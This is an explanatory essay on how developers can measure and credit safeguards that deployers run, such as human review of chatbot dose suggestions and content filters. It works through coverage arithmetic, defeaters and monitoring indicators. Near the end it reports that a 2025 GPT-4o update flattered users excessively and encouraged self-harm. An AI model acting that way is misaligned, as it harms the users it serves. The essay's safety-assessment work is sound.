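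The agency had received only two complaints in two years, but that doesn't show that employers were following the law. When investigators made 12 test calls to the city's complaint line, staff routed only three correctly. Job applicants also often didn't know that an employer was using AI, according to the state comptroller's notice, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. Applicants who didn't know this had no reason to complain about a missing notice.

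State auditors later raised a similar concern about New York City's own government. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that the city relies on its agencies to say which AI tools they use.

### What developers publish about enforcement

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI uses automated classifiers and human reviewers to find content that breaks its policies. OpenAI may warn, suspend or ban users who repeatedly send such content, and it investigates unusual API traffic. These methods won't usually reveal that a deployer has failed to add a human reviewer of its own.

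*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on whether they disclose 100 kinds of information. Five of these concern the usage policy, including how the company enforces it and whether it publishes enforcement statistics. The companies averaged 69% on these five. Anthropic scored 100%, OpenAI 60% and Meta 40%.

Anthropic's full score means that it publishes some statistics about enforcement, but the score doesn't show how many of its deployers comply. None of the 100 items measures what share of deployers have added a required safeguard. The companies did well on "downstream mitigations", averaging 75%, but that part covers things like whether a developer offers protections and guidance to the businesses that build on its model. A developer can get those points even if no deployer uses the protections or guidance.

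Scores for data about how people use the models averaged only 25%. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to other businesses, say they lack information about how much deployers use the models and for what purposes. Wan and colleagues give a developer the point if it admits it lacks a piece of information and names who has it. A high score can therefore mean that a developer has been open about what it doesn't know.

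The nonprofit Partnership on AI also tracks whether 13 developers report incidents and policy violations, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). But a count of violations doesn't measure what share of deployers comply. If a developer bans 500 accounts in spring and 1,000 in summer, violations may have doubled, or the developer may have become better at finding them.

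To give a compliance rate, a developer would have to publish how many deployers a rule covers, how many of them the developer checked, how it chose them and how many passed. For example, it might report that 4,000 deployers must have human review, that it inspected 250 of them, chosen at random, and that 200 of those had it.

### From 48 of 60 clinics to coverage

None of the studies of custom GPTs or hiring tools measured how many deployers have a person review the model's output, so a developer that relies on this safeguard needs to collect its own figures. Suppose it picks 60 clinics at random from those whose chatbots suggest doses, inspects their review logs and finds that 48 meet its condition. The estimate is 80%, but a different 60 clinics would probably have given a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval allows for this. Wilson's formula works well for small samples:

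(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is 0.8, *n* is 60 and *z* is 1.96, which gives an interval of about 68% to 88%. To narrow it to about five percentage points either side, the developer would need to inspect roughly 250 clinics.

The interval counts every clinic equally, however little it uses the model. Suppose the 60 deployers' chatbots make 100,000 dose suggestions a month. Five large hospital groups account for 70,000 of these, in equal shares, and 55 small clinics share the other 30,000 equally. The same 48 passes could then mean very different coverage:

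| Which deployers pass | Share of deployers | Share of dose suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| All 5 large groups and 43 small clinics | 80% | 93% |
| 2 large groups and 46 small clinics | 80% | 53% |

The developer should check every very large deployer and a random sample of the rest, then weight each deployer's result by its number of dose suggestions, leaving out harmless traffic such as questions about opening hours. Outsiders can seldom weight results this way because, as Wan and colleagues found, no company publishes detailed figures on how much people use its main model.

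Use of the medical GPTs was even more uneven. The 15 most popular had at least 1.5 million conversations in total, more than the 5,334 least used combined. Ogundoyin and colleagues sampled the 1,000 most used GPTs, 250 from the middle of the range and 250 from the bottom. They flagged 54.3% of the top group, 48.0% of the middle and 33.6% of the bottom as non-compliant. The top group is overrepresented in their overall figure of 49.8%. If the 5,233 GPTs outside the top group were split evenly between the middle and the bottom, about 43% of all medical GPTs would be non-compliant by the same standard.

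Products from one company also tend to pass or fail together. A single author had published 690 of the medical GPTs. If one software company supplies 30 of the 60 clinics, a fault in its review queue could make all 30 fail. The sample then contains less information than 60 unrelated products would, so the interval should be wider than 68% to 88%. Staffing can still vary between clinics, so the developer should record software faults separately from missing reviewers.

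Some deployers won't be on the developer's list. Suppose 1,000 clinics use the model to suggest doses, but the developer can identify only 600 because the rest buy through resellers. If 80% of the 600 comply and nobody has checked the other 400, the compliance rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 48% to 88%, before allowing for sampling error. When clinics run downloaded weights, the developer may not even know how many clinics use the model.

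Clinics that refuse an inspection leave a similar gap, and those without reviewers have the most reason to refuse. Developers themselves have become less willing to take part in outside assessments. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% a year earlier. The developer should report refusals alongside passes and failures instead of quietly replacing the clinics that refused with more willing ones.

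A clinic may also review drafts more carefully when it expects an inspection. The developer can ask for logs from past dates of its choosing and repeat some checks without warning. Suppose it makes surprise visits to 20 of the 48 clinics that passed, chosen at random, and only 15 pass again. If the 12 that failed the first time would still fail, the estimate for all 60 falls from 80% to 60%. A deployer may also recognise a tester's account and turn on a stricter filter for it, so testers should sign up the way ordinary customers do.

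## Calculating how much the argument may count

Once a developer has estimated a safeguard's coverage and effectiveness, it can calculate how much risk is left:

remaining risk = initial risk × (1 − coverage × effectiveness)

The credit, as a share of the initial risk, is coverage times effectiveness. If half of the risky use happens where deployers have a filter, and the filter prevents 60% of the harm there, it prevents 30% of the harm overall. Anthropic used a similar breakdown in its August 2026 risk report. As quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), it divides the risk from misaligned models into the probability of a problem, the expected harm if it occurs, and the "fraction of harm unmitigated". For a deployer's safeguard, that fraction is 1 − coverage × effectiveness.

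### The formula for the clinics' review

| Quantity | Meaning for dose suggestions | Evidence | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial risk | Harmful suggestions that would reach patients in a year if nobody reviewed them | Dosing tests on the model as clinics run it, multiplied by the number of suggestions | Testing the model without a protection that clinics always have, then counting that protection twice |
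| Coverage | Share of those harmful suggestions that arise at clinics with working review | Inspections, weighted by use | Counting clinics instead of suggestions |
| Effectiveness | Share of harmful suggestions that reviewers correct at those clinics, less any harm they add | Seeded-error tests that include good drafts | Counting errors that reviewers notice but don't correct |

The 60 clinics that make 100,000 dose suggestions a month make 1.2 million a year. At a rate of one harmful suggestion in 200, the initial risk is 6,000 harmful suggestions a year. If reviewers correct a third of those they see, roughly the rate in the experiments with doctors, about 4,140 still reach patients at 93% coverage and about 4,940 at 53%. Even if every clinic reviewed every draft, 4,000 would reach patients, so improving the reviews would help these clinics more than reviewing more drafts.

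Weighting clinics by their number of suggestions assumes that each suggestion is equally risky. But a clinic that skips review may also be careless about the medicines list it sends to the model. If the model's error rate were twice as high at the clinics without review, a safeguard that covered 53% of suggestions would cover only 36% of the harmful ones. In that case, the developer should use 36% in the formula and also use a higher initial risk.

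The developer can also weight each error by its harm and use the same formula. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) includes harm from the start, calculating risk as how often a chain of events starts, times the probability that it runs to the end, times the size of the harm.

### A filter that most deployers install

Suppose a filter stops 60% of harmful outputs wherever deployers install it. Without the filter, all the products built on a model would produce a total of 1,000 harmful outputs a year. The developer learns that 80% of deployers have installed it.

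| Case | Coverage | Cut in harmful outputs | Left, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky use is the same at every deployer | 80% | 48% | 520 |
| The 20% of deployers without the filter carry half the risky use | 50% | 30% | 700 |
| Coverage high enough to halve the risk | 83% | 50% | 500 |
| Every deployer installs the filter | 100% | 60% | 400 |

A developer whose survey counted companies instead of risky use might assume that deployers' safeguards cut harmful outputs by 48% when the real cut was 30%. If there would be 1,000 harmful outputs without safeguards, the developer would expect 520 and get 700, over a third more.

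This filter can't cut the risk tenfold at any coverage, because that would mean preventing 90% of the harm, and the filter prevents only 60% even when everyone has it. The credit can't exceed either the coverage or the effectiveness, so even a perfect filter would only halve the risk at 50% coverage. A tenfold cut from a single safeguard therefore requires both to be at least 90%. If the filter were 95% effective, coverage would have to reach about 95% as well.

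The formula also shows where to focus effort. Raising coverage from 50% to 60% would increase the cut from 30% to 36%, while raising effectiveness from 60% to 70% would increase it to 35%. A ten-point gain always helps more when it goes to the lower number, though one may be much easier to improve than the other.

Both numbers are uncertain, so the credit should be a range. Murray and Barrett's team has experts give each quantity a most likely value and an interval. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws random values from those ranges thousands of times and records the results. If coverage is probably between 40% and 60%, and effectiveness between 50% and 70%, multiplying the two low values gives a cut of 20% and multiplying the two high values gives 42%. Both estimates are unlikely to be that far off in the same direction, so a simulation would give a narrower range of about 22% to 38%. This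 holds only if the two errors are unrelated, so the wider range is safer if both estimates came from the same overly favorable self-reports.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) judges calculations like this by whether their assumptions are transparent, whether they are calibrated against real data, and whether someone has tested how much each input changes the result. The 48% figure does not meet the last two criteria because its developer never checked where the risky use was.

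### Two safeguards that the same deployers skip

The second safeguard is human review, which corrects half of the harmful outputs wherever deployers do it and also has 50% coverage. The filter alone leaves 70% of the risk, and review alone leaves 75%. Together they leave 0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5% of the risk, a reduction of 47.5%.

This multiplication is valid only if a deployer without the filter is as likely to do reviews as any other. But a company that skips one safeguard may well skip the other.

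| How the safeguards overlap | Left, out of 1,000 | Cut |
|---|---|---|
| Deployers skip each one independently | 525 | 47.5% |
| The same deployers skip both | 600 | 40% |
| The same deployers skip both, and reviewers catch only outputs that the filter would have stopped | 700 | 30% |
| Every deployer has exactly one of the two | 450 | 55% |

When the same deployers skip both safeguards, half of the harmful outputs meet no safeguard, so those 500 get through, along with 100 of the other 500. The error from multiplying grows as the safeguards improve. If two safeguards were each 90% effective and had 80% coverage, multiplying would give a figure of 78 harmful outputs getting through per 1,000, but with full overlap 208 would get through, more than two and a half times as many.

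The developer can avoid guessing by measuring one more number, *b*, the share of risky use where both safeguards are in place. If *c* is coverage and *e* is effectiveness, the share of risk left is

1 − *c*₁*e*₁ − *c*₂*e*₂ + *b* *e*₁*e*₂

In the example, *b* is 25% if deployers skip the safeguards independently and 50% if the same ones skip both. To estimate *b*, inspectors only have to record which of the two safeguards each deployer they visit uses. A separate survey for each safeguard wouldn't be enough to estimate it.

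This formula still assumes that reviewers do as well on outputs that get past the filter as on any others. They might not, since the filter and the reviewers could both be good at spotting crude errors and bad at spotting subtle ones. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives the general rule that the chance of A and B both happening is the chance of B times the chance of A given B. The chance that both safeguards miss an error is therefore the chance that the filter misses it times the chance that a reviewer misses an error *which the filter has already missed*. If the filter misses 40% of errors and reviewers miss half of those, 20% of errors get through. If reviewers miss all of them, 40% get through and the review adds nothing. A clinic can measure how many of these errors reviewers miss by running its seeded errors through the filter and giving reviewers only the ones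 that pass.

Murray and Barrett raise the same concern about safety cases in general. They note that simple ways of combining confidence in many claims often rely on the doubtful assumption that the claims are independent. They also point out that high confidence in the overall claim requires extremely high confidence in each supporting claim. If ten independent supporting claims are each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 60%.

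### People who look for the weakest deployer

A determined attacker, unlike a patient, can look for a product without the filter, so average coverage is a poor guide to what he will find. Such attackers do use these models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including hacking, fraud and biological misuse.

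If 80% of deployers have the filter, someone who tries products at random has a 67% chance of finding one without it in five tries and an 89% chance in ten. If 95% have it, the chance is 40% in ten tries and 92% in fifty. He would probably do better than random, since people share the names of products that don't refuse. Once he finds one, he can use it for all his requests, and the filter then checks none of them.

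Time is a better measure of a safeguard's effect on an attacker. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that pays a red team to get past its safeguards and records how long each harmful request takes. The developer then estimates how many would-be attackers would give up because of the extra time. To apply this method to deployers' safeguards, the red team must also be allowed to look for products that lack them. If getting past a filter takes 40 hours but finding a product without it takes three, the filter delays an attacker by three hours.

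The rule in Clymer and Gabrieli's report of assuming that some users will pursue the best strategy available to them suits this kind of argument. The developer should therefore calculate the risk of determined misuse using the most easily exploited deployer an attacker could reach. Unless the developer can ensure that every deployer has the safeguard, this usually means giving the safeguard no credit.

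Many people who ask for something harmful aren't determined, and some will give up when the first product refuses. The developer can count these people separately from those who go on to try other products. If 900 of the 1,000 harmful outputs go to people who try only one product, the filter at 50% coverage prevents 270 of those outputs. It prevents none of the 100 that go to people who try others, so it reduces the total number of harmful outputs by 27%. But if each of those 100 does 50 times as much harm as one of the others, the filter prevents less than 5% of the total harm.

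Anthropic found a gap of this kind in its own safeguards. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, rated the risk of its models helping someone make known types of chemical or biological weapon as "very low but not negligible". The safeguards it cited included classifiers that block dangerous answers in real time, and manual vetting of users exempt from them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in its August report that those classifiers hadn't run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on the models. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and covered about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but Anthropic wrote that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of those vendors.

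A coverage figure might not have revealed the problem. Even if those exchanges had made up 1% of all traffic, the classifiers would have had 99% coverage, and an attacker could still have gained access to the other 1% by applying for a job. Anthropic's review found no clearly concerning misuse, and the company thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk. It still changed its February rating to "low" and said the discovery made it more likely that other, unknown gaps exist. The February report missed the problem because it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". A developer could make the same mistake by calculating coverage only for the deployers on its list.

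Covering every partner is feasible when there are only a few. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how, after incidents in outside test environments, the company asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Anthropic could inspect each of these organisations, though it could never inspect every customer of its API. Until it inspects them, their promises are its only evidence that they follow the practices.

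### Numbers in published safety cases

No published safety case appears to include an estimate of the share of deployers that will add a safeguard. Clymer and Gabrieli's report comes close in principle, because one of its six steps is for the developer to justify assumptions about the setting in which a model will run. Its examples include the claim that companies allowed to fine-tune a model "will follow the terms of service", but it contains no estimate of how many will comply.

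The 2025 example by Clymer and Weinbaum's team goes furthest in quantifying safeguards. Its model multiplies the expected number of attempts to cause a large-scale harm by the damage from each success and the average chance of success, which depends on how much time attackers are willing to spend. The team lists six assumptions, including that attempts are independent of each other. It admits that some are false but says developers can make all of them conservative. The team calls its calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

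That safety case also depends on the claim that the safeguards will stay in place. The claim rests partly on the argument that nobody outside the developer is likely to be both willing and able to remove them. This is plausible for the case's imaginary developer, which runs the filters and bans accounts itself. It fails when deployers run the safeguards, because every deployer can remove its own filter and some will want to save the money spent on running it.

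Reviewers have criticized assumptions that lack numbers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* found that Google DeepMind hadn't published any calculation of the risk or defined "severe harm", so the reviewers had to supply their own definition. They also challenged a premise that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, which they found rested on an intuitive analogy. Their counterexamples included the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a faulty software update sent out over four million orders in 45 minutes. A premise that clinicians' review stops harmful doses would face the same kind of challenge. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) similarly called on one developer to explain in advance why its planned safeguards would keep the remaining risk within its tolerance.

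Publishing numbers gives reviewers something more specific to dispute. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic estimated three probabilities for new kinds of biological weapon: a 1% to 10% chance that a given well-resourced group tries to develop one, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that someone then uses or accidentally releases the weapon. Multiplying these gives a range from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 500 for each group. Mowshowitz thinks several of the figures are too low. He also objects that the steps aren't independent, since groups would be much more likely to try if they expected to succeed. A reader can recalculate the risk with his numbers, but couldn't have done so if Anthropic had written only "unlikely".

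An outside review can also miss a bad assumption because it doesn't cover the part of the report that the assumption affects. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part on automated research in Anthropic's February report, but the missing classifiers affected a different part.

In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Schuett, Williams and colleagues advise against deciding whether to release a model by comparing estimated risk with a risk threshold, and suggest also using thresholds for what the model can do. The formula is still useful if a developer follows this advice. The developer can learn, without trusting any estimate of the total risk, that a filter will never reduce that risk tenfold.

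### Three ways to count unverified safeguards

Developers rarely know the true coverage, so they need a policy for safeguards they haven't checked. Suppose the developer's terms require every deployer to install the 60% filter. Inspectors have confirmed that deployers who account for 30% of the risky use have installed it. Deployers who account for another 40% say they have, and the rest haven't answered. In fact, the filter is in place for half of that 40%, and none of the deployers who didn't answer has it, so actual coverage is 50%.

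| Policy | Coverage counted | Cut | Left, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count nothing unverified | 30% | 18% | 820 |
| Count a discounted amount | 44% | 26% | 736 |
| Count legal and contractual duties in full | 100% | 60% | 400 |
| What actually happens | 50% | 30% | 700 |

The best argument for **counting nothing unverified** is that the developer must inspect deployers before it can take credit for their filters. Otherwise the developer, which picks the assumptions and profits from a favourable answer, could simply assume that the filters exist. The actual harm is also unlikely to exceed the resulting estimate of 820, provided the inspected deployers keep their filters on. But that estimate is 120 too high, and Clymer and Weinbaum's team warns that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf". A developer might withdraw a useful product, or pay for a second filter where deployers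 already have a good one.

Those who favour **a discounted amount** can reply that an unchecked claim is still evidence, though weak. The 44% in the table comes from spot checks. The developer tested 40 of the unchecked claims, from deployers of similar size, and found 20 to be true. The 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from 35% to 65%. The developer used the low end, counting 35% of the unchecked 40%, or 14 percentage points, and added this to the confirmed 30%. The resulting estimate, 736, is close to the truth and slightly cautious.

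Without spot checks, the discount would be a guess, and a developer under pressure to launch could keep adjusting it until the product passed. If only a tenth of the unchecked claims were true, 796 harmful outputs would remain, but a developer that had halved the claims would have predicted 700. The developer should therefore choose its discounting rule before it sees the results. It also shouldn't apply any such discount to determined misuse, where even the true average would be misleading.

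**Counting duties in full** also has a serious argument behind it. Deployers control their own products and have agreed to the terms. If developers had to allow for every customer that might break its contract, careless deployers would make a model look unsafe even for careful deployers to use. In this example, though, a developer following this policy predicts 400 harmful outputs and the public gets 700, or 75% more. Makers of car parts rely on their customers in a similar way, but carmakers have to verify that they comply, and these deployers don't. Schuett and Williams's team recommends that developers take extra steps to manage the risk from what others build on their models.

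The figure of 400 is a correct estimate of the harm that would remain if every deployer complied. A deployer deciding whether to use the model needs this estimate because it knows whether its own filter is on. Coverage for its own product is either 100% or zero, regardless of other companies' negligence. The developer can give that deployer the 60% figure as a claim conditional on the filter being on, and use measured coverage for claims about all deployers.

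## Revising the argument when deployers skip a safeguard

A coverage figure describes only the period in which the developer measured it. If clinics later stop reviewing drafts, the argument will still contain the old figure until somebody notices and changes it.

Safety engineers use the word "defeater" for a fact that undermines a step in a safety argument. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a drone can fly safely in the current wind, which unexpected turbulence at a higher altitude would defeat. When clinics skip the review, that defeats the assumption that a clinician checks each dose.

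*Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for more rigorous safety cases, distinguishes rebutting defeaters from undercutting ones. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a log that shows no clinician's decision for thousands of drafts. An undercutting defeater removes the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false. For example, the developer might learn that the clinic's software records "approved" whenever a draft has waited an hour. Clinicians may still be reviewing most drafts, but the log is no longer evidence that they are. The developer then needs better evidence to tell whether the review process needs fixing.

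### One safeguard or several

The damage depends on what else supports the claim. The clinics in the earlier calculation make 1.2 million dose suggestions a year, of which 6,000 are harmful. Suppose the developer claims that no more than 4,500 of these reach patients. (Most people would find that limit far too high, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.) The claim needs all three of these statements to be true:

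- The model makes no more than 6,000 harmful suggestions a year, *and*
- clinicians review at least 75% of suggestions, *and*
- they correct a third of the harmful ones they review.

Review is the only safeguard in this argument, so the claim fails if coverage drops below 75%.

Now suppose one clinic claims that no dose above a drug's maximum reaches a patient. Its reviewers have caught every such dose in the seeded-error tests, and its software also checks for them. Either safeguard could support the claim alone:

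- The software blocks any dose above the maximum, *or*
- a clinician rejects it.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* uses the term "layered" for arguments in which every part must hold, and "barrier" for arguments in which other safeguards remain if one fails.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) found that 95% confidence in a seven-part layered argument about cyberattacks required 99.3% confidence in each part. The paper suggests that supporting one claim with several different arguments might help. If two independent arguments are each 90% likely to be sound, there is a 99% chance that at least one is. But the clinic's two safeguards aren't independent if the software and the clinician both look up maximum doses in the same faulty table.

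A developer can check whether its argument depends on a safeguard by assuming the safeguard stops nothing and recalculating. Without review, all 6,000 harmful suggestions reach patients, so the developer's claim fails. The clinic's claim about maximum doses still holds because the software blocks doses above the maximum. The clinic should restore the review anyway, since the next software fault would otherwise reach a patient.

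### Keeping the argument current

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises safety cases for advanced AI because they concentrate on the decision to release a model. In other industries, engineers start the safety case early in development and maintain it until the system goes out of service.

A dynamic safety case links claims to measurements, so that a change in the measurements prompts someone to revise the argument. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) does this for an aircraft that taxis by itself, attaching indicators to the claims and assumptions in the aircraft's safety argument. Later that year, Cârlan and colleagues proposed dynamic safety cases for frontier AI. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* builds on such ideas with a pattern for systems that keep changing. The developer declares limits for the indicators in advance,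 then compares each version with the one before and checks that its indicators stay within those limits.

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, requires indicators of this kind. Each indicator is tied to a particular claim and compares a measurement with a threshold. As Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, crossing the threshold means the claim is false, and the company must respond. The response can range from lowering the vehicles' speed to grounding the whole fleet.

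For the clinics, the indicators might be:

| Assumption | Indicator and threshold | Owner | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians review at least 75% of suggestions | Recorded decisions divided by requests, each month; 77% | A named safety manager at the developer | Find and fix the cause; withdraw the claim below 75% |
| Reviewers correct a third of harmful drafts | Seeded-error results over the past year; one third | The head of clinical safety at each clinic | Give reviewers more time, and use the lower figure in the calculation |
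| At most one suggestion in 200 is harmful | Dosing tests before each change of model or prompt; one in 200 | The developer's head of testing | Keep the old version |
| The prompt lists every medicine | Weekly comparison of 50 prompts with medical records; one missing drug | A named engineer at the software company | Hold suggestions for affected patients |

Each owner needs the authority to act without asking the sales team.

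The first threshold is 77% rather than 75% because repairs take time. In the example safety case by Clymer and colleagues, a hypothetical developer assumes it needs a month to respond to a new danger, so it forecasts the risk a month ahead and acts before the risk reaches the limit. If the clinics' coverage has never fallen by more than two percentage points in a month, and a repair takes a month, the developer has to start the repair at 77% to keep coverage from falling below 75%.

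That margin won't help if coverage drops sharply, so Clymer and colleagues also require an upper limit on the risk in the month after the safeguards suddenly stop working. For the clinics, the limit is 500 harmful suggestions reaching patients in that month, compared with about 367 a month at 80% coverage.

The developer also has to avoid false alarms. A developer with thousands of clinics might inspect a fresh random sample of 60 each month. If 80% of all its clinics had working review, the share in the sample would fall below 75% by chance about one month in eight. Counting the recorded decisions for every suggestion avoids this problem.

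Under UL 4600, a company can't rely solely on indicators that record harm after it happens, such as a count of patients who took a wrong dose. It also needs indicators that warn of trouble before anyone is harmed, such as a rise in the number of drafts per reviewer. Ratiu and colleagues point out that a claim can be false even when none of its indicators has crossed a threshold, as would happen if clinicians approved every draft unread. They propose monitoring the indicators themselves. If a patient is seriously harmed while every reading looks normal, the developer needs better indicators.

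Gohar and colleagues add that preset monitoring triggers don't deal with changes of context. A clinic might start offering the chatbot to pregnant women, for whom some blood-pressure drugs are dangerous, and every indicator in the table could stay the same. The argument should therefore expire on a fixed date, or as soon as a clinic adds a new group of patients. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* likewise advises reviewers to ask how long a safety case remains valid and why.

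### When coverage falls from 80% to 55%

Suppose the clinics' logs contain a clinician's decision for 80,000 of the 100,000 dose suggestions in May, but for only 55,000 in June. A software company that supplies many of the clinics has released an update that automatically sends patients any draft left in the queue for an hour.

At 80% coverage, the developer expected 4,400 harmful suggestions a year to reach patients. At 55%, it expects 4,900, above its limit of 4,500. The coverage assumption and the main claim have both failed. The model's error rate hasn't changed, and neither has the share of errors that clinicians correct in the drafts they do review. A clinic with a complete log can still rely on the claim for its own patients.

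The extra 25,000 unreviewed suggestions in June probably included about 125 harmful ones, of which clinicians would have corrected about 42. So the week's work has to include those patients as well as the software:

1. On the first day, the safety manager withdraws the main claim and tells the clinics and anyone else who relies on it. She also asks the software company whether clinicians really missed these drafts or the log failed to record their decisions, but she doesn't wait for the answer.
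2. By the second day, the software company stops the automatic sending. If it can't, it turns off dose suggestions at the affected clinics and leaves the chatbot to collect readings and give urgent-care advice.
3. By the third day, clinicians start checking the suggestions that went out unread. At four minutes each, 25,000 would take almost 1,700 hours, so they begin with the largest dose changes and the patients who have reported symptoms.
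4. By the end of the week, the developer has recalculated the risk and chosen a lasting repair.

The safety manager should also write down what happened, because the people who remember it will eventually leave. Gohar and colleagues recommend recording how someone found the defeater, which version of the system it affected, why it matters, what the repair can't do, what would reopen the question, and how much risk remains. In this case, the record would name the software update and state that restoring the queue doesn't make clinicians read more carefully. The main claim should return only after the logs show at least 75% coverage again.

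### Comparing the repairs

The developer has several ways to respond. The speeds below are rough estimates for a developer that hosts its own model.

| Repair | Cost | Speed | What the developer can then verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the deployer | Very little | Hours | That the deployer received the warning |
| Suspend the deployer | Patients lose the service, and the developer loses income | Hours | That the account sends no more requests |
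| Narrow the permitted use | Careful clinics lose dose suggestions too | Days to change the rule, longer for clinics to comply | Whether products still suggest doses |
| Have the model refuse, or disclose that it is AI | Careful deployers lose some control | Days for an instruction, months for retraining | How the model behaves in tests |
| Switch filters on by default, and approve any opt-out | Computing costs and false alarms for everyone | Weeks | Which accounts have no filter |
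| Require a recorded approval before a message or action goes out | Engineering work and reviewers' time | Months | Who approved each one, and when |
| Withdraw the claim | Lost sales, or a regulator's objection | The same day | Nothing new |

A warning is a reasonable start when a software company has made a mistake and is willing to fix it. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* lists stronger steps, including required changes to a project, suspension, termination and reports to the authorities. A suspended clinic may move to another company's model and still not review the model's drafts. Its patients would then be no safer, although the developer's figures would improve. FoloToy put its teddy bear back on sale about two weeks after the company's suspension became public, and parents couldn't tell which model the bear used.

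If the developer could suspend exactly the clinics behind the 45,000 unreviewed suggestions, clinicians would review all of the remaining 55,000 a month. About 2,200 harmful suggestions a year would reach patients, well under the limit of 4,500. This would support a new claim that covers fewer clinics and only the period after the suspension. The old claim would still be false because patients received unread suggestions in June, so the developer has to correct its estimate for that month. Anthropic similarly raised a risk rating from February after learning that its classifiers hadn't run on some platforms.

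The developer could narrow the chatbot's use to collecting readings and explaining existing prescriptions, and forbid it from suggesting doses. A ban is easier to check than a review, because a tester can ask about dizziness and see whether the chatbot suggests a new dose. But the ban would also deprive careful clinics of the product's main benefit.

If deployers skip a safeguard, such as a notice telling patients that they are talking to an AI, the developer can change the model instead. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks deployers' instructions above the user's but below OpenAI's own rules. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude lets deployers adjust many default behaviours, but bars the model from denying that it is an AI to someone who sincerely asks. The developer can test that behaviour itself, whatever the deployer writes in the system prompt. It is a weaker safeguard than a notice,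 though, because a patient who never asks isn't told. The model could instead open every conversation by stating that it is an AI, but a clinic's software could delete that sentence before the patient saw it.

Human review is harder to replace this way because the model can't detect whether a clinician is on duty. If it suggested doses only when the system prompt mentioned a clinician, a clinic could add that mention without hiring one.

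Microsoft applies default safety policies to all the OpenAI models on its cloud except Whisper, which transcribes speech. The default filter blocks prompts and replies that it rates as medium or high severity in any of four categories of harm. Deployers need Microsoft's approval to turn a filter off, but not to change its severity levels.

Under Microsoft's rule, filters are on by default, so a deployer that does nothing still has them. The developer can also use its own records to calculate coverage, the share of risky use that is filtered. If 3% of the risky use came from accounts without filters, coverage would be 97%. But these filters wouldn't catch the clinics' wrong doses.

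**Recorded approval** is the repair that best fits the clinics' problem. The developer or reseller would hold each dose suggestion until a registered clinician approved it. Without a reviewer, the message would not go out, whereas the monthly figures would show the problem only the next month. The same software could also hold an AI agent's actions for approval, such as sending a prescription to a pharmacy. To protect patients' privacy, it could run in the clinic's own cloud account and send the developer only the number of suggestions and approvals.

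An approval shows that someone clicked a button, so the clinics would still need seeded-error tests.

The developer should immediately withdraw the claim for these clinics and stop the unreviewed suggestions, then require recorded approval before it makes the claim again. In general, a developer can take over a safeguard that needs only the text of the conversation, such as a filter. When a safeguard needs a clinician or the patient's record, the developer has to depend on the deployer, but it can withhold the output until the deployer provides what the safeguard needs.

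### Models that anyone can download

Few of these repairs work once a developer has released a model's weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. After an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It couldn't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, because nobody can reliably stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have.

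OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that some businesses will need extra safeguards to match the protections in OpenAI's API.

The developer can publish a corrected version, but as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a fix works only where deployers adopt it. If the clinics that install the new version account for 40% of dose suggestions, the fix covers only that share, and the developer may have no way to learn what the share is.

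Narrowing the permitted use is equally weak. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that usage policies for open-weight models are often missing or not binding. Even an explicit ban may achieve little. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites the alleged military use of Meta's models despite a prohibition in their licence.

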